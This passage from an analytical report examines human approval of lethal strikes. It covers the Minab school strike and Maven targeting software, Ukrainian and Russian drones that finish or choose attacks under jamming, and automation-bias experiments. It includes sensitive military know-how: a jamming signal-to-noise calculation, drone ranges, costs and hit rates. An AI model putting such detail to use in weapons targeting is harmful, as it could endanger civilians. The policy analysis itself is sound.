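or 14 teams working round the clock. With twelve-hour shifts that means 28 teams, and with three people in each, 84 people. Hour-long reviews would require 42 teams on duty at any moment. Reviewers could also have started earlier. Spread over the 30 days in which the Pentagon was moving forces into the region, a thousand hour-long reviews come to about 33 hours of work a day, which four teams could do in ten-hour shifts.

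The 86 seconds could still apply to the approval stage. If a single officer had to approve every target during those 24 hours, he would have had that long for each on average, or less if he slept. Targets that appeared on the day also had less time than the average for the whole list. If 300 of the thousand were new and one team handled them all, it had under five minutes for each.

RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says humans alone could not have achieved the first-day tempo. That may be true of sorting the intelligence and matching weapons to so many targets. Reviewing the finished list takes less work, and a headquarters like CENTCOM's could probably have assembled 28 teams to do it.

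CENTCOM has not released how many people reviewed targets or how long they took. The available staffing figures are for people who work on preventing civilian harm. One official told The Economist that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for this work by 90 per cent. CENTCOM's civilian-harm team was down to a third of its former size, with the heaviest losses among those who helped to plan strikes or sat with the people carrying them out.

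Critics quote the 86 seconds, but there is better evidence that the review was rushed. In *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation republished by the Los Angeles Times, officials said the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault in the last days of February, which compressed the time for finalizing targets. Caine's account of years of planning can also be true, because a site can sit in a database for years and still get only a hurried look before officers put it on the final list.

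Some of the hurry had a military reason. Caine said that an Israeli action set the timing of the opening strike and that surprise was essential. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that officials valued Maven's speed because it let them keep hitting Iranian forces before they could recover. Surprise and speed are good reasons to strike missile launchers on the first morning, but weaker reasons to include a fixed site that nobody had rechecked, because CENTCOM could have left it for later in the week.

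### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds on the morning of 28 February, while classes were in session. In WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), Jeremy Scahill of Drop Site News said a preschool teacher recalled that the second explosion came soon after the first and she led her five- and six-year-olds into the street as the school burned behind them.

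Counts of the dead differ, partly because some are early estimates.

| Source | People killed | Children killed |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, March | at least 175 | most of them |
| The prosecutor in Minab, early April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Iranian state media, as Lyngaas reported in May | no total | at least 168 |
| Bloomberg, September | more than 150 | at least 123 |

The prosecutor's list is the most detailed. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, breaks its total of 156 into 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, a pregnant teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Drop Site's reporters, who spoke to families and rescuers, also arrived at 156. The higher totals are probably overstated, and nobody has explained the small gap between the counts of 120 and 123 children.

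The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the compound and had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly coloured walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

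An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them. But the note went into a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The main database still listed the site as a Guard facility, so staff loaded it into Maven along with many other potential targets. The civilian protection units never reviewed the site.

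The stale entry would have undermined several later checks. A building listed as a Guard facility would presumably not be on a no-strike list, so checking that list would not reveal the error. An estimate of civilian harm would count the people inside as military personnel. And a cruise missile has no crew who might see a playground and hold fire.

Israeli analysts had met the same fault in Gaza. One told The Economist that strikes had often killed civilians because Hamas had left a building and families had moved in, and that the military did not recheck its targets often enough. Rechecking takes work, but the amount is manageable. Suppose a database contains 5,000 sites and analysts look at each one every six months. That is about 28 sites a day, which three analysts could cover at an hour each. (The numbers are invented, but CENTCOM's database also contains thousands of targets.)

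### What investigators have found

A preliminary internal review had concluded by early March that the United States was likely responsible. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the review blamed a targeting mistake during strikes on the adjacent base. The government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said in July that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

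The full investigation began in March. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials have told Bloomberg that the investigation has been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon says it is continuing. In October 2026, Hegseth's advisers were planning to withhold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also calls for its release. UN investigators said in September that there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

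The officials who spoke to Bloomberg listed overreliance on AI among several causes, along with the outdated intelligence, the compressed schedule and the cuts in civilian-protection staff. According to 24ur, some personnel expected Maven to warn them if its data were old or contradictory, though it is not clear why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the data others put into the system or for finding flaws in that data, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Since the strike, the company has added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and look for reasons not to attack.

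If this account is right, the staff took the lack of a warning from the software as a sign that the target was sound, and AI contributed by making people less careful about an error that a person had made years before. The public evidence does not show that Maven singled out the school or ranked the site highly, or that Claude processed it at all.

The strike might also have happened without Maven. In 1999 American planners, who had no such software, bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, partly because the databases that should have warned them still listed the embassy at an old address. The evidence about Minab comes mostly from anonymous officials speaking to one news organization, and some of them may prefer an explanation that spreads the blame. The full report could settle part of this if investigators recovered a record of what Maven displayed to the staff, but it is not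 certain that they did. According to Hehir, when the Pentagon was asked about deaths in American strikes in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been involved.

Gary Corn, a former lawyer for the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that investigators in a case of this kind would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. A reviewer would probably have accepted the school as a naval facility even after 20 minutes with the database entry, but a minute on Google Maps might have been enough to stop the strike. The hurry still mattered, because people short of time are less likely to look beyond the record they are given.

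### The hearing of 16 September

Anna Mysyshyn and Joseph Chapa testified in September before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that cannot pass legislation. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), covers autonomous weapons and decision support systems, the category that includes Maven. The other witnesses were Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch and Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

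The Minab strike closely fits Mysyshyn's testimony, reported by Military Times, that the person approving a strike often lacks the information to challenge it. Facts that would have justified a refusal existed, but the people who could have refused apparently did not see them. Chapa's warning that complex systems can be hard to reconstruct afterwards fits less well, because investigators could trace the main error to an ordinary database entry and a note from 2019. The warning would apply more to a strike based on a language model's summary of hundreds of reports.

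The witness list included no one from the Pentagon, CENTCOM or Palantir, so the hearing could examine what approval should involve but was unlikely to reveal how many people reviewed the Iranian targets or what they saw on their screens.

### When machines gather and interpret the intelligence

A more general argument is that officers lose control well before the approval step. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) applies this argument to agents built on language models. Such an agent plans how to reach a goal, uses tools such as databases and sensors, checks the result and tries again until it marks the task as complete.

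In her example, a commander tells the agent that a hostage may be on one of several trucks and asks it to find out which. The agent searches the available feeds, finds in three of them a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes, and gives a probable answer with its reasons. Nobody told it which cameras to use, that clothing would be the clue, or how much evidence was enough. The commander can accept or reject the answer, but the agent has made most of the choices that produced it.

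Davidovic argues that human judgment must be able to affect what the military believes about a target. An agent that decides what to look for and how to interpret conflicting reports takes over the work of forming those beliefs. Proposals at the United Nations and elsewhere call for human judgment when forces deploy a weapon, or shortly before. By then the officer is judging the agent's account, so she thinks his judgment comes too late to affect how the agent formed it. She concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use such agents to combine intelligence or manage battles where lives are at stake, now or in the foreseeable future.

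She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with agents of this kind. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents that help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", but the role that The Economist describes for Claude is much more limited than that of the agent in the hostage example. The War on the Rocks essay goes further than Davidovic and asserts that AI already "reaches the verdict itself". But the verdict that the school in Minab was a military site appears to have come from an old database entry.

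Commanders have always depended on other people's interpretations. A general in 1991 did not listen to the intercepts himself, and nobody concluded that his approval was meaningless. But he could call in the analyst, ask what else the report might mean and hear a colleague disagree. After an American strike in Kabul killed civilians by mistake in 2021, reviewers could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. An officer can also question a language model, but its explanation may not match how it reached the answer. If every staff uses the same model, they may all misread a certain kind of report in the same way, whereas separate analysts would be more likely to differ.

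The Minab strike supports Davidovic's argument and shows that it applies beyond agents. Final approval seems to have done nothing to correct the false description of the target, and that error did not require an agent acting on its own initiative. Approval is a weak check whenever the officer has only one account of the target, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Davidovic is persuasive that agents would make this situation more common, but less so when she ties the problem to their special features, since a neglected database can also cause it.

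The number of sources on a screen can also mislead. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed sites have become schools or homes, and a reviewer checks all 1,000 against a second source. If that source is a recent satellite image that reveals nine in ten of the changes, the reviewer removes 18 sites and two remain. If it takes its label from the original database, all 20 remain, though the screen shows two sources in agreement. A system that draws on 150 sources helps only to the extent that some of them have independent information about the site.

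An officer who cannot check the description of a target can still decide whether a correctly described target is worth attacking. The War on the Rocks essay describes a hypothetical enemy commander who is a lawful target but is secretly in contact with a group exploring a ceasefire. Even if software identifies him correctly, a person still has to weigh the benefit of killing him against the harm to the talks, so the final approval matters a great deal. But the essay also warns that software can narrow the options before a commander sees them, and that questioning the software's reasoning may use up the time it saved. If the commander's ceasefire contact is mentioned in a report that Maven ranked low, the officer may never learn about the contact.

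A guest commentary for RUSI proposes moving the human decision to the planning stage, where people have full information and no deadline. Its model is the June 2025 attack on Iranian nuclear sites, in which the strikes took less than an hour, and which it contrasts with the improvised authority of the 2026 campaign. Planners can examine a few nuclear sites more closely than a thousand targets, but the school in Minab was a fixed site that had been in their database for years. An earlier decision would have helped only if somebody had looked at a recent picture of the school or found the analyst's note from 2019.

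## Ukraine's drones under jamming

A drone pilot in Ukraine may study a target for several minutes and then lose the radio link to his weapon in the last seconds of its flight because the enemy is jamming it. The officers who approved strikes in Gaza and Iran did not face this problem. Ukraine and Russia have both responded to jamming by letting software finish the attack, and critics treat this as their best evidence that a person can no longer approve every strike.

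### How a drone loses its pilot

Most attack drones near the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video, usually through goggles. A radio link carries the pilot's commands to the drone and the video back to him. An ordinary drone drifts off course or crashes if it stops receiving commands, and the pilot cannot see where to steer it if he loses the video.

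A jammer drowns out the link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a jammer beside the target has a growing advantage as the drone approaches:

noise ÷ signal at the drone = (jammer power ÷ pilot's transmitter power) × (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

In an invented example, a pilot flies a drone at a tank 10 kilometres away that carries a jammer as powerful as his own transmitter. Halfway there, the drone receives noise and signal at equal strength. One kilometre from the tank the noise is 81 times stronger than the signal, and at 200 metres it is about 2,400 times stronger. Real links vary, but one that can cope with noise 100 times stronger than the signal would fail about 900 metres from the tank. The pilot would therefore lose control just as he would start to see the target clearly.

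The ground can block the link even without jamming. By the horizon formula used earlier for ships, a pilot whose antenna stands 4 metres high loses line of sight to a drone 20 kilometres away once it drops below about 8 metres, even on flat ground. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) describes a pilot with the call sign Mex who hit what appeared to be a Russian tank at that distance. He said his crew could not have done it without guidance software.

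Jammers cover only some frequencies and a limited area, and they need recharging, according to George Barros, an American military analyst interviewed in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026). Pilots can look for a gap in the coverage. NV's *Ukraine's drone swarms systematically dismantle Russian frontline logistics* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a Russian military blogger complained that Ukrainian drones had moved to new frequencies to get past the jamming.

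### When the pilot lets go

Terminal guidance lets a drone finish its flight without a link to its pilot. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes Underdog, a small module that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes for other companies' drones. The pilot flies the drone until it nears the target, then places a cursor over an object on his screen, looks at a close-up of it and selects "pixel lock". The software keeps the object in view and steers the drone towards it.

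The pilot makes his last decision about the target when he locks onto it. After that he can only call off the attack, and only while he still has a link to the drone. In a test that the newspaper's reporter watched, the pilot locked onto a moving car and took back control just before impact, but nobody was jamming him. At one point his screen showed the van he was sitting in as a possible target. The module steers the drone toward whatever the pilot selects, so the pilot has to tell friend from enemy.

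Surveillance drone footage had shown signs of a Russian drone team in some warehouses near the occupied village of Borysivka. Russian jammers stopped two ordinary drones before a pilot called Lipa tried a Bumblebee, a drone with terminal guidance. Lipa's navigator compared the Bumblebee's pictures with a digital map and agreed that they had found the right building, and Lipa handed control to the drone. It lost its connection on the way down and hit an outside wall. It is unclear whether the explosion harmed anyone. Two people had checked the building against more than one source before the attack, but neither could have stopped it if a civilian had appeared at the door.

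The farther from the target a pilot locks on, the longer the drone flies on that earlier decision. At 25 metres a second, a drone locked on at 400 metres, the limit of NORDA's early modules, reaches its target 16 seconds later. By summer 2025 the company's software could lock on at 2,000 metres, or 80 seconds before impact. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that a competing system from The Fourth Law takes over for the last 500 metres. NPR's reporter watched a pilot lock onto a car and let go of the stick.

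A pilot who locks on from farther away also sees the target in less detail. With a wide-angle camera that spreads 1,280 pixels over a 90-degree view, a truck six metres long spans about ten pixels at 400 metres and two at 2,000. Better cameras and zoom lenses help, but accounts differ on how much. One Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognize targets at 500 metres, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, gives an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat. If the manufacturer is right, a pilot who locks on from 500 metres or more has to rely on a surveillance drone or the software's classification to identify the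 target.

### Four ways to control the attack

Most of these figures are estimates or claims, and the hit rates are the least certain.

| Arrangement | Last human decision about the target | Range | Price | Reported hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio control | Just before impact, if the link holds | Up to about 30 km | From about $350 | 10–20% or 30–50%, depending on the source |
| Fibre-optic control | Just before impact | Usually 15–25 km, at most about 50 km | About $2,500 for a 50 km cable alone | No reliable figure |
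| Terminal guidance | At lock-on, up to 2 km away | That of the drone carrying it | The drone plus a module | 70–80%, from interviews |
| Search within an area | When the crew chooses the area and the type of target | More than 100 km for the Hornet | $5,000–6,000 for the Hornet | Above 80%, from a Russian Telegram channel |

In December 2025, The New York Times reported that drones under full human control remained far more abundant than those with autonomous features and caused most battlefield wounds. The Institute for the Study of War puts the 2025 output of FPV drones at about two million in Russia and nearly three million in Ukraine. CSIS gives a hit rate of 10 to 20 per cent. An unnamed Ukrainian official gave a higher range in 2024 and said that success had fallen to that level, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. The estimates may differ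 because they cover different units and amounts of jamming.

**Fibre-optic drones** unreel a thin glass cable that carries commands and pictures that jammers cannot block. The pilot can watch the target until impact and turn the drone away at any moment before then. Russia adopted these drones on a large scale in 2024 and took Ukraine by surprise, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). By January 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry had delivered 352,000 in roughly half a year, but a Ukrainian military analyst told the newspaper that they made up no more than 15 per cent of all drones along the front.

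Russia appears to rely more heavily than Ukraine on drones guided by fibre-optic cable. One Ukrainian pilot, judging from his own part of the front, had the impression that Russian crews had almost completely switched to them. Russia's Knyaz Vandal, one such drone, can fly up to 40 kilometres and often waits on the ground in ambush. Its manufacturer claims to make up to 50,000 a month, but nobody outside Russia seems to have confirmed this.

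The spool of cable weighs more than a kilogram, and a kink in the bare fibre can ruin it. One Ukrainian crew made three or four trips under fire to fetch drones that turned out to be defective. Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) reports that the price of a 50-kilometre spool rose from about $300 to about $2,500, and that both sides import most of their cable from China. At that price, a cable drone costs over $2,800 per hit even if it never misses. A $350 radio drone that hits 15 per cent of the time costs about $2,300 per hit, though it cannot fly as far. Shorter cables cost less, so fibre compares better at 15 kilometres.

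**Terminal guidance.** The 70 to 80 per cent hit rate also comes from CSIS, which says that crews using terminal guidance often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Those numbers are consistent with the hit rates, since a weapon that hits 75 per cent of the time needs 1.3 attempts on average and one that hits 15 per cent of the time needs about seven. But some of the people interviewed build these systems, and Ukrainian forces expected a strike within a "reasonable radius", not on an exact point.

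Soldiers have been less impressed. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade called AI targeting "still raw, unfinished tech" that handled moving vehicles badly, Euromaidan Press reported. An officer who brings new technology into another brigade told The New York Times that AI-guided weapons tend to be less accurate than those under skilled human control. These accounts are consistent with the higher hit rate, because a good pilot with a clear picture may well beat the software but cannot steer at all once the signal is jammed.

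Ukraine's use of AI-guided drones has grown, though more slowly than it hoped. It bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of its total. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million drones (Breaking Defense, 2025). NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of that year. Other companies also supplied modules, but human-flown drones were reportedly abundant in December, which suggests that Ukraine fell well short of that goal. The military journalist David Axe dates large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for FPV drones and 2026 for longer-range drones (*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, 2026).

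Russia's early systems had similar trouble. Footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone, locking onto an armoured vehicle and then swerving into a pile of debris. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* found no real confirmation of the Lancet's AI features in 2023 beyond promotional videos and Russian media reports. In May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light drone that attacks by itself after an operator has chosen the target.

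### Drones that search for their own targets

The Hornet is the most important test of whether human approval of strikes has ended. It is a fixed-wing drone from Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Ukrainian crews send it along roads far behind the Russian front to attack supply trucks. Nine of the 13 strike videos that France 24 examined showed attacks more than 80 kilometres from the front line, beyond the reach of any fibre-optic cable in use.

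Sources disagree about whether the Hornet's pilot or its software chooses the target. Barros says the Hornet can select its target by itself and recognize a Russian truck without a connection to the pilot, although he adds that the exact role of AI remains unclear. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, says drones of this class home in on their targets semi-autonomously. Axe's newsletter says Hornets "autonomously hunt" for trucks (Trench Art, 2026, *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone*). The manufacturer declined to comment on the piloting system, and the Ukrainian army did not answer France 24's questions. The published videos don't settle the question, because a red square around a truck shows that the software has marked it, but not whether a pilot then confirmed the attack.

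Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to September 2026, most of them with AI guidance and targeting, according to an unnamed defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). Outside analysts can see only part of this use. RSIS cites 130 strikes on logistics vehicles by drones of this range in May 2026, as assessed by analysts. The two figures can't be used to calculate a hit rate because they cover different months and kinds of target. The claim of more than 80 per cent success comes from a Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones. The channel's analysts had no obvious reason to flatter the Hornet, but they may have wanted to alarm their own commanders.

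Russia may have let drones choose their own targets earlier. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert described Russian drones that flew in groups of up to six, found and selected targets, and did not need an operator to authorize the strike. The Institute for the Study of War noted that Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day in tests. The description closely matches the V2U, which EurAsian Times says can fly autonomously or be piloted over the mobile phone network. As with the Hornet, a drone that can choose its own target may not have done so on a particular flight.

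Sources disagree on whether machines that choose targets are easier to deceive than people. Breaking Defense reports that Ukrainian decoys, such as fake rocket launchers, routinely fool Russian drone operators and fool machine vision even more easily. CSIS reports that AI helps to see through decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. Both could be true for a time, because each side keeps changing its decoys and retraining its software. A successful decoy wastes a drone, but software that mistakes a civilian van for an army truck can kill people whom a pilot checking the target would have spared.

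### Link, time and attention

Carey argues in his post for the Lieber Institute that approving each strike requires a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. He cites the jamming, a belt about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front where drones have made movement close to suicidal, and operators who say they face more engagements than they can meaningfully review.

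His argument about the link is persuasive for long distances. If a jammer breaks the connection before the drone has found a truck, the only options are to abandon the flight or let the software choose the target. The argument is weaker at shorter range, because typical fibre-optic drones can reach across most of the belt he describes. Terminal guidance also preserves human approval as long as the link lasts until lock-on, though the pilot loses the chance to change his mind. Ukraine can also keep some long-range links. Its forces use Starlink, a satellite network that is almost impossible to jam, while Russia has largely lost access to it, according to the Kyiv Independent.

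Attackers often have enough time to decide whether to strike. A drone flying at 25 metres a second takes more than six minutes to cover 10 kilometres. A pilot who first sees a vehicle from one kilometre away still has 40 seconds, which is enough to look for a red cross on its side but not to consult a lawyer. Russian software has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, but a pilot can decide within minutes. The people who lack time are usually the targets. In The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), a Ukrainian drone pilot whose knee was shattered by a drone said he could not even pick up his rifle before it reached him.

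Automation is easier to justify in defence against incoming drones. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that enemy systems can decide in microseconds while human control takes minutes, hours or days. He sells autonomous drones, and his comparison ignores the minutes that a weapon spends in flight, but he is right that human control can be too slow in large raids. Russia launched 1,567 attack drones at Ukraine on 13 and 14 May 2026, an average of one every 110 seconds, and presumably the rate was much higher at the peaks. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy such drones without a person approving each one, according to The Cipher Brief. A mistake is also less likely to kill anyone because the target has no crew, though the wreckage can still fall on a street.

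How much attention an operator can give each target depends on how many people share the work. According to Forces News, Ukraine's military claims that its drones hit 33,019 Russian soldiers in December 2025. That is one every 81 seconds. But if 1,000 crews (an invented number) shared the fighting and needed seven attempts for each hit, each crew would have flown seven or eight attacks a day, which leaves time to look at every target. Time runs short when one person supervises many drones. If an operator watches twenty and each finds a possible target every ten minutes, he has 30 seconds for each target, with no breaks. Carey writes that Ukraine is moving toward having fewer operators supervise more aircraft.

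People still approve many attacks individually. Lipa and his navigator approved the Borysivka strike themselves, and reporters from The New York Times and NPR watched pilots select the target in tests. In June 2026 the Norwegian journalist Marius Valle wrote in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that pilots still flew the drones manually to the target and that, for military reasons, full autonomy was hardly desirable even if possible. The Hornet has made such general statements harder to accept. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported the same month that AI-guided drones in Ukraine were increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevented human control. Carey is therefore wrong about the war as a whole, though his claim may hold for a growing part of it.

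A drone pilot with a perfect link may still choose to attack civilians. Russian FPV pilots in southern Ukraine, who see exactly what they are about to strike, have hit people who were clearly civilians so often that the practice has become known as a "human safari". A United Nations inquiry concluded that the tactics amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Human control made deliberate murder possible in these cases, but it also meant that a particular person had chosen each victim and could answer for it in court.

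### The shortage of pilots

Armies also want autonomy because drone pilots are being killed, a reason that has little to do with how long a decision takes. Rubicon, a Russian drone warfare unit, hunts Ukrainian drone crews behind the front. One brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its operators in a week, according to The Cipher Brief, and another lost most of its vehicles, launch sites and antennas. Wounded soldiers may wait one to three days for evacuation.

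Replacements are scarce. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov disclosed that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that two million men of military age were evading mobilization. Frontline units operate at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorized strength. If 70 per cent of pilots were lost, each remaining pilot would have to fly more than three times as many missions to keep up the same number of attacks. This shortage makes software that finishes or chooses attacks attractive even when the target is not urgent, such as a truck parked for the afternoon.

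People can be kept out of danger and still make the decisions, however. In late 2025, armed Ukrainian ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days while soldiers controlled them from safe locations and reloaded them every 48 hours. In the near term, Fedorov similarly aims to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country. That would protect operators but not reduce the number needed, and it would require links that survive jamming over much longer distances.

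Terminal guidance also makes pilots easier to train. Soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS. A person still chooses the target, but may have very little experience telling a command vehicle from an ambulance through a shaky camera. Russia also has an incentive to make pilots easier to train. Its drone forces recruited only 16 per cent of their target over four months, a Ukrainian drone expert told the Kyiv Independent.

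### Ukraine's plans and rules

Fedorov, then first deputy prime minister, told The New York Times in 2025 that Ukraine was trying to "stimulate development of every stage of autonomy". The Cipher Brief reports that his ultimate goal is full drone autonomy. The defence ministry already describes long-range drones that navigate by comparing the ground with stored satellite images, then switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach (Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026)). President Volodymyr Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

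Ukrainian officers told CSIS that they wanted as much autonomy as was useful, with human input limited to the decision to engage. In March 2025 this view was widely shared but was not a written strategy, and Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon. The law of armed conflict still applied, but it does not require a pilot to confirm each target. That requirement seems to have come mainly from military practice and from how companies designed their products. It conflicts with full autonomy when a drone loses contact before finding a target, because the pilot cannot then confirm one.

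Soldiers have practical reasons to keep a person involved. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to remain necessary in the medium term. The operator guides the drone to an area, he says, where it can search alone if it loses contact. He warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could make the drone a threat to civilians or friendly troops. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports the same fear of friendly fire among sources on the Ukrainian side and even some Russians.

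Outsiders would find it hard to check whether either army followed a rule requiring a pilot to confirm each target. The New York Times notes that many Ukrainian systems with a human override are cheap, and that skilled programmers anywhere could copy and modify them. Investigators who recover a crashed drone can identify its camera, processor and antennas, but they would also need the software and the crew's settings for that flight to learn whether a pilot had to confirm the target.

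## Experiments on people who approve machine recommendations

After a real strike, nobody can be sure what the approving officer would have decided without the machine's advice. In an experiment, researchers know the right answer, can make the machine give wrong advice on purpose, and can count how often people notice. They have tested students, members of the public and West Point cadets this way. The US Air Force has also compared attack plans written by its operators with plans produced by software.

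### When a reviewer reduces errors

Suppose that software labels 1,000 vehicles as missile launchers, but 100 of them are civilian trucks. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) An independent reviewer spends two minutes on each vehicle, compares the original image with a second source and rejects 80 per cent of the trucks. He also wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the real launchers. Another reviewer, who usually agrees with the software, examines a fifth of the vehicles just as carefully and approves the rest after ten seconds each.

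| Reviewer | Trucks struck | Launchers wrongly spared | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | none |
| Independent | 20 | 45 | 33 hours |
| Usually agrees | 84 | 9 | 9 hours |

The reviewer who usually agrees prevents 16 wrong strikes, all among the 200 vehicles he examined. He spends more than two hours approving the other 800, which only delays the strikes. A reviewer who sees only the software's label delays the whole list without preventing any wrong strikes.

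The independent reviewer prevents 80 wrong strikes but lets 45 launchers escape. He reduces the total number of errors only if

wrong labels ÷ right labels > share of right labels he rejects ÷ share of wrong labels he catches

The right-hand side is 0.05 ÷ 0.8, or 0.0625, so he helps if the software is wrong more than about 6 per cent of the time. If it were wrong only 1 per cent of the time, he would prevent 8 wrong strikes and lose about 50 launchers. A commander who thinks striking a civilian truck is ten times as bad as losing a launcher might still want him, because the threshold then falls to about 0.6 per cent.

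Human approval is therefore most useful when the machine errs fairly often, the reviewer has independent evidence, and a wrong strike is much worse than a missed one. Experiments can measure how many of the machine's errors people catch.

### Retargeting missiles on paper

In the early 2000s the US Navy was developing a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight, and it expected to launch as many as 128 in a single strike. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether software should recommend which missile to divert to a newly found target.

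The participants were 64 University of Virginia students who had trained for about an hour and a half and passed a quiz. Each student chose a missile twice, using a printed table that showed how much time remained to redirect each one, while a fellow student timed the decision with a stopwatch. One version of the table used symbols to rank the possible missiles, and the other had no ranking. Half of the students also received intelligence that the ranking algorithm could not take into account, which made its top choice wrong.

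The ranking made students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate overall. Those who saw a wrong ranking made more mistakes than those who saw a right one. This last result is weaker than it looks, because each student seems to have seen either a right or a wrong ranking, but the researchers used a statistical test meant for two answers from the same person. It also doesn't show whether a wrong ranking is worse than no ranking. Cummings and Guerlain cite a study that did include unaided people. Pilots facing ice on their wings did better with correct advice than with no advice, and worse with wrong advice than with none.

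Because of the experiment, the researchers changed their design so that in the next prototype, software would find the missiles that could reach the target, and the operator would choose among them without a recommendation. This division is sensible because software can calculate fuel and distance, but the best choice may depend on information the software doesn't have.

### Identifying aircraft in seconds

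Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each did ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, an adviser suggested an answer after participants gave their own, which they could then keep or change. A few rounds had no advice, for comparison. The researchers described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as thoroughly tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was right.

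Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

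These rates don't measure automation bias directly, because a changed answer was sometimes a correction. The task was also very hard for most people. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given them 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

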